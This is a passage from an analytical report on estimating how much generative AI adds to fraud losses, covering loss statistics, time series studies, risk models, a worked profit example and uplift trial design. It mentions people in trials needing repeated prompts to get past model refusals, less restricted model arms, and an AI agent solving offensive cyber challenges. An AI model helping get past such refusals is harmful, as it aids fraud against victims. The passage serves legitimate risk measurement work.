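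Lukosiute and colleagues give good reasons to ignore the much larger figures in circulation. In a 2018 model, the RAND Corporation arrived at $22.5 trillion, about 22% of world GDP, by assuming that every company in a sector loses the same share of revenue as companies with recorded cyber incidents. But those incidents were recorded because they were unusually costly.

The four-factor identity counts only stolen money, so its closest baselines are about $68 billion for US consumers, £3.2 billion for individuals in England and Wales, and very roughly $200 billion for individuals worldwide.

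### Losses before and after ChatGPT

Reported losses to the FBI doubled in the three years after ChatGPT appeared, but they had been growing faster before.

| Year | Reported losses | Growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $4.2 billion | |
| 2021 | $6.9 billion | 64% |
| 2022 | $10.3 billion | 49% |
| 2023 | $12.5 billion | 21% |
| 2024 | $16.6 billion | 33% |
| 2025 | $20.9 billion | 26% |

To turn this into an AI effect, an estimator has to guess what would have happened otherwise. Three simple guesses give very different answers.

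| Assumed path after 2022 without AI | Losses in 2025 without AI | Implied effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Same dollar increase each year as in 2020–2022 | $19.5 billion | +7% |
| Same percentage growth as in 2015–2020 (about 31% a year) | $23.0 billion | −9% |
| Same percentage growth as in 2020–2022 (about 57% a year) | $39.6 billion | −47% |

The last row isn't good evidence that AI nearly halved fraud. Growth of 57% a year couldn't have lasted, and the pandemic may have temporarily raised the growth rate by moving more of life online. But there is no obvious reason to prefer the first row either, and it is the only one in which AI increased fraud.

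The growth since 2022 could have causes other than AI. Cryptocurrency was involved in $11.4 billion of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, more than half the total, and it can make stolen money easier to cash out with or without AI. Inflation also raises the dollar amounts. Victims may also have become more willing to report fraud. If the share of losses they report rose from 14% to 17%, reported losses would rise by 21% with no change in fraud.

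Breaking down the growth in reported losses gives some weak clues about AI's effect. The number of reports to the FTC rose by about 15% in 2025, and the average loss per report rose by about 10%. So the growth came from both more victims and bigger losses, and experiments on AI have barely measured its effect on the size of losses.

Reported losses to government impersonators rose by about 17% in 2025, and losses to business impersonators by about 15%, compared with 27% for all fraud, according to the FTC. This is surprising, because cloned voices and convincing fake messages should help most directly with impersonation. Losses to imposter scams have roughly tripled since 2020, while total fraud losses have grown more than fivefold. Investment scams now account for about half of the total. These figures count somewhat against the idea that voice cloning drove the overall increase, but not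 against a large effect from chatbots and translation, which help with the long conversations that investment scams need.

### A statistical test around ChatGPT's release

Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, looked for an abrupt change in cybercrime when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a trend to the data before an event and tests whether the level or the slope changes afterwards. Their equation was

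**weekly reports = β₀ + β₁ × weeks since start + β₂ × release + β₃ × weeks since release + error**

"Release" is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 after it. β₀ is the level at the start, β₁ is the weekly trend before the release, β₂ is the sudden jump at the release, and β₃ is the change in the trend afterwards.

Luu and Samuel fitted this equation to two sets of reports. The first contains 464 million IP addresses (the numbers that identify devices on the internet) reported to AbuseIPDB from January 2022 to October 2023. System administrators use this website to report addresses involved in hacking, spam and other abuse. The second contains 281,115 reports of cryptocurrency scams made on Chainabuse from January 2021 to October 2023. Standard errors are in brackets.

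| Coefficient | Malicious IP addresses per week | Crypto-scam reports per week |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level (β₀) | 3,931,000 (179,000) | 529 (85) |
| Trend before release (β₁) | 14,110 (7,331) | 4.2 (1.5) |
| Jump at release (β₂) | 1,120,000 (249,000) | 722 (155) |
| Change in trend after release (β₃) | −16,670 (9,377) | 10.2 (5.0) |

Both jumps are statistically significant. At the release, the fitted trend was about 4.6 million addresses and 950 scam reports a week, so the jumps are increases of about 24% and 76%.

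The later decline in malicious addresses was estimated at 16,670 a week. Luu and Samuel call this trivial compared with the initial increase of 1.12 million, but the weekly declines add up. By the end of the data, the gap between the fitted line and the projection without ChatGPT had shrunk from 24% to about 6%, and at that rate it would have disappeared about 67 weeks after the release. The estimate of the decline is too imprecise to rely on, but a useful new criminal tool should become more common over time, which would widen the gap. The scam reports fit the AI explanation better, since their gap kept growing.

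Each week's count tends to resemble the previous week's, which makes ordinary standard errors too small. The researchers also fitted a model that allows for this, and controlled for the price of Bitcoin when analyzing scam reports. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but the one in scam reports could now be anywhere from 58 to 1,342 a week. The evidence for a continuing rise was no longer significant.

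The more serious problem is that there is no comparison series, so the equation counts any change around the end of November 2022 as an effect of ChatGPT. Luu and Samuel say that adding a comparison series would help to rule out other explanations, and they warn that causal conclusions need caution.

Christmas could also explain the jump. The AbuseIPDB data contain only one December, immediately after the release, and the equation has no term for the season. If online abuse rises every winter, the estimated jump would include that rise.

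The collapse of FTX, one of the largest cryptocurrency exchanges, in November 2022 is an even more obvious possible explanation for the scam reports. Customers who had lost access to their money were natural targets for scammers offering to recover it, and the news may have prompted other people to report old scams. Controlling for the Bitcoin price doesn't remove these effects.

The reporting sites may also have grown. Companies can connect their security systems to AbuseIPDB and report addresses automatically, so a few large new contributors could add many reports without any change in crime. The researchers didn't adjust either series for the number of people or systems reporting. They could have divided the counts by the number of active contributors, or counted only reports from contributors who were active throughout the period.

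The timing of the jump is also a problem. It begins in the model one day after ChatGPT's release, but criminals would have needed time to learn about the tool, change their methods and find victims, and victims would have needed time to notice and report the crime. The fitted jump could partly reflect a quick rise over several weeks, since a straight line can't follow every bend in the data, but most of an AI effect should appear in the slope rather than in the jump.

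Malicious addresses are also a poor measure of fraud. The reports include both spam and attempts to break into servers, and one offender can use thousands of addresses. Losses reported to the FBI grew by only 21% in 2023, the slowest growth in the five years shown above. The study establishes that two counts of reports rose around the time of ChatGPT's release, but its coefficients aren't suitable for estimating uplift.

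### Complaints that mention AI

The FBI's 2025 report is the first to include a count of AI-related complaints, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. There were 22,364 such complaints (2.2% of the total), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the total). The FBI uses "AI related" to describe the medium or tool behind a crime, so a complaint with this label also belongs to an ordinary category such as investment fraud.

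The average loss in an AI-related complaint was about $39,900, nearly twice the average for all complaints. This is weak evidence that AI increases the loss from a given type of fraud, because most of the difference comes from the mix of crimes. Investment fraud, which costs victims far more than other crimes, accounts for about 71% of the AI-related losses.

| Type of complaint | Average loss, AI-related | Average loss, all complaints |
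|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | about $144,000 | $118,500 |
| Everything else | about $14,500 | $13,100 |
| Total | $39,900 | $20,700 |

The gap falls to about 21% in one group and 11% in the other. Even the remaining gap may not be an effect of AI, because someone who has lost more money may spend longer working out how the scam was done.

SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* calls the $893 million "a floor, not a ceiling", because victims report only the AI they recognise. This is reasonable as a claim about AI-involved fraud. A victim who spots a fake video may mention it, but almost nobody can tell that a scammer used a chatbot to translate a message. Other errors can inflate the figure. In the large voice-phishing survey described earlier, people recognised human callers as human less than half the time, so some victims may report AI that wasn't used. Others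 may mention AI because it was the bait, as when someone sells shares in a nonexistent AI trading system.

However, uplift could be lower or higher than this figure. Suppose fraudsters steal $100 million in a year, and victims identify AI in $12 million of it. The figure would be $12 million in each of the following cases. If the same gangs would have stolen that money with human-written scripts, the uplift is zero. If AI also translated messages in scams where victims didn't notice it, and a quarter of all losses depended on that translation, the uplift is at least $25 million. If chatbots helped potential victims recognise scams and so prevented more theft than they caused, the uplift is negative.

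Even if every fraud involving AI were detected, the total could be higher or lower than the uplift, meaning the amount of fraud that AI adds. A gang that saves labour by using a chatbot in its romance scams could move the freed workers to a telephone scam that involves no AI. The extra telephone fraud would be part of the uplift but missing from the count. AI-assisted scammers may also take money from people whom other scammers would have defrauded anyway, and the count would include those losses even though they aren't part of the uplift.

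Scaling up the losses labeled as AI-related makes the label look more informative than it is. The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) multiplies the FBI's losses by about seven to allow for unreported crime and arrives at $6.3 billion of AI-enabled fraud. This assumes that victims who don't complain lose as much, and notice AI as often, as those who do. Its estimate for all crimes rose by 25.8% in a year, the same rate as the FBI's figures, because it multiplies both years by the same number.

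Future increases in the number of complaints mentioning AI will also be hard to interpret. If the number doubles in 2026, offenders may have used AI more, or the public may have become quicker to suspect it.

### Emails, forums and languages

Software that estimates whether AI wrote an email avoids relying on victims' suspicions, although it makes mistakes of its own. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written emails and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones. If it flags 10% of this year's scam emails, the true AI share is only about 7%:

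**AI share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)**

Researchers can estimate the false-alarm rate of an AI-text detector by running it on scam emails from before 2022, nearly all of which people wrote. The detection rate, meaning the share of AI-written emails it flags, is harder to estimate because offenders change models and edit the text.

An accurate figure for the share of scam emails written by AI would measure adoption, not uplift. For example, a mail provider might have received 1,000 scam emails a day before AI, and now find that AI writes half of those it receives. If the total is still 1,000, AI has probably replaced human writing, much as digital printing replaced older ways of counterfeiting. If the total has risen to 2,000 and people still write 1,000, the AI emails look more like an addition, although the volume might have grown anyway.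 Estimators therefore most need the total, which is missing from a study that publishes only the share.

Criminal forums can show which tools offenders discuss, what they pay and what they complain about. Lukosiute and colleagues recommend tracking these discussions, along with signs of AI-generated code in malicious software and changes in the labour market for fraud. Forum posts are most useful for working out when offenders adopted a tool. If nobody was discussing a tool in the month when crime jumped, the tool is unlikely to have caused the jump. The number of posts is a poor measure of the amount of crime, because sellers exaggerate, beginners ask questions and then give up, and workers trained inside a scam compound don't need to ask strangers for advice.

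The labour market may be more informative for large operations. Compounds should recruit fewer people for each dollar they steal if chatbots are replacing workers, but they might recruit more people overall if AI makes each worker more productive and cashing out stolen money isn't what limits them. Recruitment also depends on police raids and on how many people traffickers can deceive, so it would need the same careful comparison as any other indicator.

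Comparing languages comes closest to providing the control group that Luu and Samuel lacked. Few foreign scammers could write convincingly in Finnish or Icelandic, whereas many could manage English. If AI translation removed that protection, fraud by foreign offenders should have grown faster in the previously protected languages. With the same measure before and after,

**relative effect = (growth factor in protected language ÷ growth factor in English) − 1**

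For example, if losses doubled among speakers of the protected language and grew by half among English speakers, the relative effect would be 2 ÷ 1.5 − 1, or about 33%. This comparison removes changes that affected both groups equally, such as a worldwide rise in cryptocurrency. The mechanism is plausible because scammers in the compounds and in the Indonesian dating scam used ChatGPT to translate.

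Comparing losses among Finnish and English speakers would still miss part of AI's effect, because AI also helps scammers who target English speakers, and any increase common to both groups cancels out. If scammers move from English-speaking victims to Finnish ones, the comparison will overstate AI's effect on total losses. Older translation software had already weakened the language barrier before 2022, so researchers would need data from several earlier years to check that losses in the two groups had been moving in parallel. The best data would separate foreign from domestic offenders, because domestic scammers never faced the language barrier.

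### How large an effect would show up

The annual totals can make very large effects look implausible. If AI had doubled the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, losses without it would have been about $10.4 billion, almost the same as in 2022. Reported losses had risen more than ninefold in the seven years to 2022, so it would be odd if losses without AI had stopped growing then. A pandemic surge could have ended just as AI began to increase fraud, but an estimate that AI has already doubled reported fraud needs strong evidence from other sources.

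If AI had raised fraud losses in 2025 by 20%, the effect would be easy to miss. Losses without AI would then have been about $17.4 billion, having grown by about 19% a year since 2022 instead of 27%. Annual growth has varied between 21% and 64% since 2020, so nobody could tell that AI had caused an eight-point difference.

Yet a 20% increase would add $100 billion a year to global cybercrime damage, based on the estimate by Lukosiute and colleagues. Some AI companies' safety policies have treated that amount as catastrophic. An increase of about 2% would add $10 billion, and one of only 0.2% would add $1 billion. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the global totals are too uncertain to reveal such changes. The FBI series is more consistent from year to year but has much the same problem.

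Repeating the Gallup survey would help detect changes in the number of victims, but would help much less with losses. If 6% of 5,100 people are victims each year, two such surveys could reliably detect a change of a little over a fifth in the number of victims, though weighting would raise that threshold somewhat. Losses vary far more between people. If their standard deviation is five times the average, which is plausible when most victims lose little and a few lose a great deal, total losses would have to rise by roughly 80% before two surveys could distinguish the change from chance. A detectable change could also have causes other than AI.

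National totals can hide a large effect on one type of fraud. Romance scams accounted for $929 million of the losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If AI had doubled those losses, it would have added about $465 million, or just over 2% of all reported losses. Researchers looking for an AI effect should therefore start with the types of fraud where AI saves the most labour and compare them with types where it helps little, such as some card fraud.

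The statistics also lag behind the technology. The FBI's figures for 2025 mostly reflect crimes committed with models from 2025 or earlier, and long scams may have begun in 2024. Even if we knew precisely that AI had added 5% to fraud by 2025, the agents that offenders can use now could still have a much larger effect.

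## Combining the pieces into an estimate, with a worked example

Fraud statistics can't isolate AI's effect, so an estimate has to combine the four factors: offenders, attempts, success rate and take. Researchers already do this for cyberattacks, some of which are frauds. They get values for the factors by asking experts or choosing plausible numbers.

### How existing models get their numbers

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the AI risk management organisation SaferAI, models nine types of attack, from amateur phishing to espionage by a leading state. For each type, it estimates the four factors with and without AI, using the damage from a successful attack in place of the take. In its phishing scenario, a business email fraud, an amateur with a budget of up to $1,000 gets into the mailbox of a small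 company or regional bank and changes the payment details on a genuine invoice.

The team estimated the effect of AI with a Delphi study, in which experts give separate estimates, discuss them and then revise them. Nine cybersecurity experts each gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay in between. According to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one scenario took eight weeks and cost $10,000, so the human experts covered only ransomware attacks on small businesses. For the other eight scenarios, including phishing, the team had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts, and one human expert checked its answers for implausible values.

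Murray and colleagues combined the estimates with a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer draws a value for each factor from the range an expert gave, multiplies the values together, and repeats this many times. This produces a distribution of possible annual losses instead of a single figure.

Of the nine scenarios, phishing had the largest proportional increase in expected losses from the AI of late 2025. The simulated experts attributed this to AI's help with personalising emails and researching targets. The ranking is plausible, since AI also saved most of that work in the email trials, but the evidence for it is weak. No human panel estimated the phishing figures. The team also had no suitable test of deceiving people, so it measured AI ability by performance on two sets of hacking tasks, and a model's skill at exploiting software flaws is weak evidence of how well it imitates a supplier.

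The phishing baseline is also doubtful. Murray and colleagues assumed that AI gave attackers negligible help in the years their baseline data cover, partly because models could solve few of the hacking tasks at the time. But ChatGPT could already write a fluent email in 2022, so the baseline may include some AI-assisted fraud, which would make the uplift look too small. The researchers advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

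In two of the other scenarios, AI appeared to reduce expected losses. This was partly because the simulated experts thought that the tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers, and partly an artefact of how the team turned ranges into averages. For quantities with no natural upper limit, it used a distribution with

**mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6**

Suppose an expert's low, most likely and high estimates of losses are 1, 2 and 15 without AI, which gives a mean of 4, and 1, 2.2 and 4 with AI, which gives a mean of 2.3. The most likely value rises by 10%, but the mean falls by 42% because the expert allowed for a disaster only in the case without AI. Asking experts directly for the ratio between the two cases would avoid this problem.

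Anterola and colleagues use a simpler model, which multiplies the number of attacks by the success rate and the harm per success. They chose the values themselves, splitting Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion cybercrime estimate among ten types of attack, two of which are mainly fraud. The table shows their figures for a publicly available model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

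| | Phishing and account takeover | Business email fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year without AI | 80 million | 2 million |
| Success rate without AI | 10% | 17% |
| Harm per success | $10,000 | $250,000 |
| Annual harm without AI | $80 billion | $85 billion |
| Extra attempts because of AI | 20% | 15% |
| Success rate of the extra attempts | 12% | 20% |
| Added annual harm | $19.2 billion | $15 billion |

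The added harm is 24% of the baseline for phishing and 18% for business email fraud. This calculation applies the higher success rate only to the extra attempts, as if offenders who were already active gained nothing from AI. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the scam compounds, where established operations adopted ChatGPT for daily work. If the higher success rates applied to every attempt, the added harm would be $35.2 billion for phishing and $30 billion for business email fraud, nearly twice as much in total.

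Anterola and colleagues present these values as illustrations, and they chose the baseline figures so that the ten types of attack total $500 billion. If the true total were $100 billion, the added harm from phishing would fall to $3.8 billion but would still be 24% of the phishing baseline. That percentage depends mostly on the assumed 20% rise in attempts, which is not based on data.

They also estimated that if defensive AI cancelled three-quarters of the added harm from phishing, business email fraud and other common attacks, the total for all ten types would fall from $67.9 billion to $30.7 billion.

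### Why attempts are the hardest part

The human experts in the SaferAI study disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed one, while a number of attackers has no obvious ceiling. But only their disagreement about quantities grew as the hypothetical AI became more capable.

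The simulated experts had a similar weakness. Their probability estimates were always within 15% of the human ones, but their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) argues that language models could stand in for human expert panels, which are too slow and expensive for models with hundreds of inputs. On this evidence, language models are better suited to estimating success rates than numbers of attempts.

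The economics of crime also tries to predict the numbers of offenders and attempts. In the comments on *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a reader objected that attacks should multiply when they become very profitable, and that defenders should do more when losses mount. SaferAI's models include neither effect, because they treat the factors as independent and defences as fixed. SaferAI agreed that this was probably the models' biggest drawback, but said that linking the factors would require experts to estimate even more numbers. The reader preferred to ask experts for the total damage directly, since the experts would account for these effects. SaferAI replied that each expert might then have a different scenario in mind.

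A third option is to use the profit formula instead of asking experts how many attempts offenders will make. The estimator calculates how AI changes the profit from each attempt, then applies an elasticity of attempts with respect to profit. That elasticity is uncertain too, but it is a single number, and there is evidence about it from other crimes.

The estimate should also account for how defenders respond. In *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) sketch a model of phishing as a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the state of one changes the probabilities of others. The variables include how convincing the message is, how often defences detect it and how quickly defenders adapt. They don't estimate the risk, but their model includes adaptation, which SaferAI's current models leave out.

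### A worked estimate

The following example is illustrative, and all of its inputs are invented. Offenders make a million attempts a year at one type of fraud. Each attempt costs them $20, and 0.5% of attempts succeed. Each victim loses $8,000, and cash-out takes 30% of that. The expected punishment is small enough to ignore, so

**profit per attempt = success rate × take × (1 − cash-out fee) − cost**

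The average attempt takes $40 from victims. The offender has $28 of this left after cash-out, and $8 left after other costs. Victims lose $40 million a year in total.

AI then cuts the cost of an attempt to 28% of its old level, as in the earlier example in which conversation became ten times cheaper, and changes nothing else. An attempt now costs $5.60, and profit rises to $22.40, which is 2.8 times as much. If the elasticity of attempts with respect to profit is a constant e, then

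**attempts with AI ÷ attempts without AI = (new profit ÷ old profit)ᵉ**

The table shows the results for three elasticities. The last three columns assume that half of operations adopt AI and the rest carry on as before.

| Elasticity of attempts with respect to profit | Adopters' attempts | All attempts | Annual losses | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 times | 1.05 times | $42.2 million | $2.2 million |
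| 0.5 | 1.67 times | 1.34 times | $53.5 million | $13.5 million |
| 1 | 2.8 times | 1.9 times | $76 million | $36 million |

An elasticity of 0.1 corresponds to the London estimate for thefts of ordinary goods, and 0.5 is close to the estimate for copper. An elasticity of 1 is not based on a measurement, but represents a fraud that newcomers can easily take up.

In the middle row, AI-involved fraud comes to $33.5 million, of which the adopters would have stolen $20 million anyway.

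### When cash-out gets dearer and defenders respond

More thefts require more money mules, so the price of cash-out may rise. Better defences may also lower the success rate. The next table adds these changes one at a time for an operation that uses AI, with the elasticity of attempts with respect to profit at 0.5.

| | Cost | Success rate | Cash-out fee | Profit per attempt | Attempts | Losses |
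|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $20 | 0.5% | 30% | $8.00 | 1 | 1 |
| AI cuts the cost | $5.60 | 0.5% | 30% | $22.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Cash-out fee rises | $5.60 | 0.5% | 50% | $14.40 | 1.34 | 1.34 |
| Defenders respond | $5.60 | 0.4% | 50% | $10.40 | 1.14 | 0.91 |

In the last row, offenders make 14% more attempts than before AI, but victims lose 9% less. Someone who counted only scam messages would think the problem was getting worse, even though losses were falling.

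This result depends on why the cash-out fee rose. If banks closed many mule accounts, the fee could stay at 50%. But if it rose because offenders were competing for mules, it would drop once thefts fell. Suppose every operation uses AI and the fee rises from 30% to 50% when the amount stolen rises by 34%, as in the third row. After defenders respond, the fee would settle at about 35%, and losses would be about 10% higher than before AI instead of 9% lower.

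A high fee also affects operations that don't use AI. At 50%, they keep $20 of the $40 they take per attempt, which only covers their costs, so they have to adopt AI or give up. An estimator therefore can't combine a 50% fee with the assumption that half of operations carry on as before without AI.

A fall in losses also doesn't show that AI was harmless, because defences might have improved anyway. In that case, a success rate of 0.4% and a fee of 30% without AI would leave a profit of only $2.40 per attempt. Attempts would fall to 0.55 times their old level and losses to 0.44 times. Losses with AI are 0.91 times their old level, so AI has roughly doubled the fraud compared with what would have happened without it. An estimator has to decide whether each improvement in defences is a response to AI or would have happened anyway.

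### Common errors

The London study measured the elasticity of thefts with respect to the price of the stolen goods, which is close to revenue. Applying it to profit without converting it gives a much larger response. The conversion is

**elasticity with respect to profit = elasticity with respect to revenue × (profit ÷ revenue)**

In the worked example, revenue after cash-out is $28 and profit is $8, so an elasticity of 0.35 with respect to revenue becomes 0.1 with respect to profit. Without this conversion, the estimated rise in adopters' attempts would be 43% (2.8^0.35 ≈ 1.43) instead of 11% (2.8^0.1 ≈ 1.11).

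Even a correctly converted elasticity is reliable only for small changes, and here profit nearly triples. There are at least three reasonable ways to apply an elasticity of 0.5 to a change that large.

| Assumption | Rise in adopters' attempts |
|---|---|
| The elasticity with respect to profit stays constant | 67% |
| Attempts rise in a straight line with profit | 90% |
| The elasticity with respect to revenue stays constant, with the saving counted as extra revenue | 107% |

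These methods give almost the same result when costs fall by 1%. We have no evidence from crimes whose profits suddenly tripled to help us choose between them, so an estimate's range should include the results of both.

A higher success rate, like a larger take, should enter the calculation in two places, through profit and directly through losses. If AI also raised the success rate in the example from 0.5% to 0.6%, profit would be $28 per attempt, and adopters would make 1.87 times as many attempts and cause 2.24 times the losses. But it is easy to count the same gain again when two experiments measure it differently. Suppose one experiment finds that AI-written messages get 20% more replies, and another finds that they lead to 20% more payments per message sent. If the extra payments come from the extra replies, multiplying the two gains would put the success rate at 0.72% and overstate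 the losses.

Another mistake is to apply the percentage to losses that already include AI's effect. If half of operations have adopted AI and annual losses are $53.5 million, taking 34% of that figure gives an uplift of $18 million. The correct method is to divide $53.5 million by 1.34 to find the losses without AI, then subtract those from the total, which gives an uplift of $13.5 million.

New offenders need separate treatment because an elasticity applies to a percentage change in profit, and a change from a loss to a profit has no meaningful percentage. Suppose each attempt would cost a beginner $32 without AI. At the same success rate and take as everyone else, the beginner would lose $4 per attempt and so never start. If AI cuts the cost to 28% of its original level, the beginner makes about $19 per attempt.

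The analyst should therefore estimate the number of newcomers directly. If 3,000 newcomers each make 200 attempts a year, with half the usual success rate, they add 60% to attempts in the example and 30% to losses. Some of them may already be in the estimate, though, because an elasticity taken from total thefts includes anyone who started stealing during the months the study covered. The analyst should add only those who would start later.

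### Which inputs matter most

A sensitivity analysis changes one input at a time to see how much the estimate changes. This one starts from the case where half of operations adopt AI and losses rise by 34%. The input ranges are invented but meant to be plausible.

| Input | Range | Rise in total losses |
|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of attempts with respect to profit | 0.1 to 1 | 5% to 90% |
| Cost per attempt before AI, with AI still cutting it by 72% | $10 to $25 | 9% to 82% |
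| Success rate of AI-assisted attempts | 0.4% to 0.6% | 8% to 62% |
| Share of operations that adopt AI | 20% to 100% | 13% to 67% |
| Cash-out fee for all operations | 40% to 20% | 11% to 52% |
| Take from AI-assisted attempts | $7,000 to $9,000 | 17% to 51% |
| Thefts by newcomers, as a share of thefts before AI | 0% to 30% | 34% to 64% |
| Cost per attempt with AI | $10 to $2 | 25% to 40% |

The cost of an attempt with AI matters least, although it is among the easiest inputs to measure in an experiment. Once AI has cut the cost to $5.60, further reductions can add at most $5.60 to the profit from each attempt. The cost before AI matters far more, because it determines how thin the margins were. An estimator with a limited budget would do better to look for court records or leaked accounts from scam operations than to measure the price of a chatbot conversation more precisely.

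The order of the inputs in the table depends on the range given to each. If the estimator knew the elasticity to within 0.1 but didn't know whether AI raised or lowered the take, the take would move up the table. Inputs can also matter more in combination than separately, so it is worth changing a few together. For example, a higher cash-out fee does more damage to an operation whose success rate has just fallen.

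Murray and colleagues ranked the factors in their models by how much each contributed to the change in risk, and the number of attempts per attacker did not rank first in any of the nine scenarios. The simulated experts' rationale was that extra attempts would raise the risk of detection by the police and require infrastructure that attackers lacked. Infrastructure may well limit fraud too, because accounts and mules are scarce. But the simulated experts also gave much lower estimates of quantities than people did, so the ranking is weak evidence that attempts matter little.

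### How to report a range

A single figure, such as 34%, doesn't show how much of the answer depends on guesswork, and multiplying all the high values together gives an extreme that is very unlikely to occur. An analyst can assign probabilities to the inputs and calculate how likely each result is, as a Monte Carlo simulation does on a larger scale. The next table shows the results using three values for each of the two inputs about offenders' behaviour.

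| Elasticity of attempts with respect to profit | 20% adopt AI | 50% adopt AI | All adopt AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 13% | 34% | 67% |
| 1 | 36% | 90% | 180% |

If the nine combinations are equally likely, the median rise in losses is 34% and the mean is 49%. The mean is higher because a few combinations produce very large increases. A bank setting aside money for losses needs the mean, while someone asking what will most likely happen may prefer the median, so a report should give both.

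The nine combinations are equally likely only if the two inputs are independent. Offenders who respond strongly to profit are probably also quicker to adopt AI. In the extreme case, low adoption always goes with low elasticity and high adoption with high elasticity. Only the three combinations on the diagonal are then possible, and the mean rises from 49% to 72%. SaferAI's models assume that the factors are independent, so they could understate average losses for the same reason.

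The estimate could usefully be reported like this: "Compared with a world without generative AI, cheaper conversation would add about $13 million a year (plausible range $2 million to $36 million) to losses of $40 million from this type of fraud. The estimate assumes that success rates and cash-out fees stay the same, and it excludes new fraudsters who take more than a few months to start." The range covers all but the lowest and highest of the nine combinations.

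Defenders' possible responses belong in a separate scenario because they can turn an increase in losses into a decrease. Averaging the two scenarios would give a figure near zero that matches neither outcome.

### Testing a forecast of doubled fraud

The same method can show what elasticity another forecast implies. BCG, a consultancy, estimates that the cost of running scams and fraud could fall by 90% or more once AI agents can run them from start to finish, and that successful fraud could at least double. BCG shows no calculation behind either figure, so its forecast is a claim rather than evidence. If cost fell by 90% and successful fraud doubled, the implied constant elasticity of successful fraud with respect to cost would be about −0.3.

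Whether that is plausible depends on the fraud. In the worked example, a 90% fall would cut the cost of an attempt from $20 to $2 and raise profit from $8 to $26. If every operation adopted AI and nothing else changed, an elasticity of attempts with respect to profit of 0.59 would double the number of attempts. This is equivalent to an elasticity of about 2.1 with respect to revenue, slightly above the London estimate for copper theft.

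| Case, with a 90% fall in cost | Elasticity of attempts with respect to profit needed to double thefts |
|---|---|
| Worked example | 0.59 |
| Success rate also rises to 0.6% | 0.37 |
| Cash-out fee also rises to 50% | 0.85 |
| Attempts cost only $5 before AI | 3.9 |

BCG also expects agents to learn which approaches work and to draw in thousands of new scammers, both of which would make a doubling more likely. But it urges banks to detect and freeze more payments, and doing so would make a doubling less likely. A doubling is a reasonable high estimate for a labour-intensive scam with thin margins and easy cash-out. It is much less plausible for a fraud that was already cheap to commit, like the one in the last row.

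## What an uplift study should measure

The worked estimate was most sensitive to how strongly offenders respond to profit, what an attempt cost before AI, and how often AI-assisted attempts succeed. An experiment can measure success rates and how many hours each stage takes with and without AI. It can't measure how offenders respond to profit, so anyone making an estimate also needs evidence from criminal markets, banks and offenders.

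### Which groups to compare

In a randomised trial, researchers assign people to groups, called arms, by chance and give each arm something different. A fraud trial can do this with people playing the offender, people playing the target, or both. Giving AI to some of the "offenders" shows how it changes the time, money and skill they need. Sending AI-written messages to some of the "targets" and human-written ones to others shows how AI changes the success rate.

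| Arm for people playing offenders | What a comparison with the row above shows |
|---|---|
| A written brief, with no web or AI | |
| Web search, with AI tools blocked | What the internet already provided |
| AI with its normal safeguards | Uplift from AI as companies sell it |
| AI with fewer safeguards, on the researchers' own machines | How much help the safeguards withhold |

If money is short, researchers can drop the arm without web search, since a real beginner would look things up, but they have to keep the web-search arm. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 novices eight weeks in a laboratory to attempt tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. One arm had the internet with AI blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. The other also had leading AI models, without the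 classifiers that normally screen out dangerous requests. In the AI arm, 5.2% completed the core tasks, which would have looked alarming without the comparison to the web-search arm, where 6.6% completed them.

A "no AI" control arm is harder to define than it used to be. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run uplift studies, who described how AI has become part of everyday software. For fraud, the obvious difficulty is translation. Offenders had translation software before 2022, so a study of what generative AI adds should let the control arm use that older software. A developer who wants to know what a new model adds should give the control arm the models that anyone can already use.

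The gap between the safeguarded and less restricted arms will exaggerate the value of safeguards if participants have to stay with one model. Letting the safeguarded arm switch to any public model, as offenders would, gives a fairer figure. Researchers should also measure how long people take to get past refusals, because these delays add to an offender's time and effort even when the model eventually helps. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, ran a trial with 157 people for the UK AI Security Institute. Half of those with AI met a refusal, and 40% of that half needed three or more follow-up requests.

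Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, recommend another arm in which the AI does the task alone. In the cybersecurity trial, almost nobody completed the harder challenges, with or without AI. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, then gave the same challenges to an AI agent running on models available in April 2026. It solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total, with very little human help. This shows how quickly a trial of people with chatbots can go out of date, though it doesn't prove that the people were holding the AI back, because the agent used newer models than they had. Researchers can cheaply rerun an AI-alone arm for each new model without recruiting more participants.

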